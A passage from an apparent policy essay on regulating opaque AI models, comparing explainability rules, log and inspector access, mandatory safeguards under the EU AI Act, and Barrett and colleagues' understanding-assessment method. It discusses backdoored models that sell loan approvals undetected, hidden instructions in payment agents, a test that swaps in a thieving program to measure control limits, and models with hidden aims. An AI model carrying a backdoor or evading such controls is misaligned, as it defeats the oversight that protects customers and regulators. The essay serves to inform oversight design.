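Rudin's rule would do little about language models. No interpretable model writes software as well as they do, so the rule would permit them. A strict ban on opaque models would exclude them, but it would mean giving up AI for tasks such as writing software.

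### Explanations on request

The EU and South Korea already have versions of an explainability rule. Its most reliable benefit is that people can correct errors in their data. For example, an applicant who learns that the bank recorded an income of €30,000 can point out that it should have been €40,000. Regulators could make explanations more reliable by requiring testable statements of the kind the EU court suggested and checking a random sample of them.

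An explainability rule is still a poor security rule, partly because of who asks for explanations. If someone sells loan approvals through a backdoor in a bank's model, the applicants who buy them won't ask why they were approved. Honest applicants who ask will get accurate reasons, because the backdoor didn't affect them.

### Logs and inspector access

A rule on logs and access is better suited to finding fraud because an inspector can look at the approvals as well as the refusals. It would also let the inspector replay incidents such as the payment agent's.

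The AI Act lets authorities see a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks prove insufficient. For a neural network, they would also need the weights. A good rule would therefore require companies to preserve the exact model version used for each decision, and let the inspector choose which records to examine.

Inspectors can check logs much more easily than explanations. If 1% of a company's log entries lack an important detail, an inspector who picks 300 entries at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one incomplete entry. Inspectors have no comparable test for whether 1% of a large model's explanations are false, because nobody has the true explanations to compare them with.

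The rule has considerable drawbacks. Full logs can contain customers' personal data and employees' passwords, which makes them a target for theft. The rule also needs inspectors, but the AI Act currently relies heavily on companies assessing themselves. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, its procedures for outside assessors currently cover only biometric systems. A developer can even decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list is exempt, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

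### Making safeguards compulsory

If a company can't explain its model, a government could require other safeguards instead. The EU has just begun to do this for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its developer has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. These can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its outputs. The safeguards must demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, but the developer doesn't have to explain how the model produces images.

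Regulators can enforce this rule because they can prompt a system for the forbidden images and see what it produces. They can't test for a backdoor this way without knowing the trigger. A better rule for agents would require limits that hold even if the model is completely hostile. An inspector could replace the payment agent's model with a program written to steal, leave every other control in place, and measure how much money it can move before someone stops it. The company would fail if the total exceeded its declared limit.

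This test covers backdoors, hidden instructions and ordinary mistakes, and it is hard to pass with documentation alone. The regulator still has to decide how large a loss is acceptable. Like other external limits, the test becomes less useful as agents gain more authority.

### Assessing how well people understand a model

Barrett and colleagues propose assessing the people who decide to release or use a frontier model. A manager would have to state in writing that their understanding is sufficient for the decision, and support this for four things:

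- the decision they are making
- how they have framed it, and why
- the system and the setting in which it will operate
- the argument that it is safe

For each one, the manager has to show they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it in light of new evidence. They also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. A separate document sets out whether the safety argument is coherent, rests on real evidence, agrees with other sources and uses simplifications that are close enough to the truth.

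This could make a vague claim easier to judge. For example, Anthropic claimed a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how Claude Mythos Preview behaves in unusual situations, but there was no agreed standard for "reasonably comprehensive". With Barrett and colleagues' method, an assessor could ask for predictions about situations Anthropic hadn't tried, then run the model and count how many predictions were right.

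The method doesn't require anyone to understand the model's internals, so a manager may write that nobody knows why the model behaves as it does, provided the safety argument doesn't depend on knowing why. The assessor can concentrate on limits placed on the model from outside if the argument relies on them. But if the argument relies on the model having no hidden aims, the manager will have to admit that today's methods can't establish this.

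The evidence for the proposal is thin. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people, and on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that applying the method changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also designed tests of a manager's understanding, but nobody has taken them. We don't know whether the tests would distinguish a manager who understands a system from one who has rehearsed the answers, possibly with an AI's help.

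Companies that buy AI would also need more information from developers. The fictional robot company could build its safety argument on one that Google DeepMind had provided. Barrett and colleagues say that developers don't currently give customers such arguments for general-purpose models, so a real manager would have to list as unknown many things that the developer may already know.
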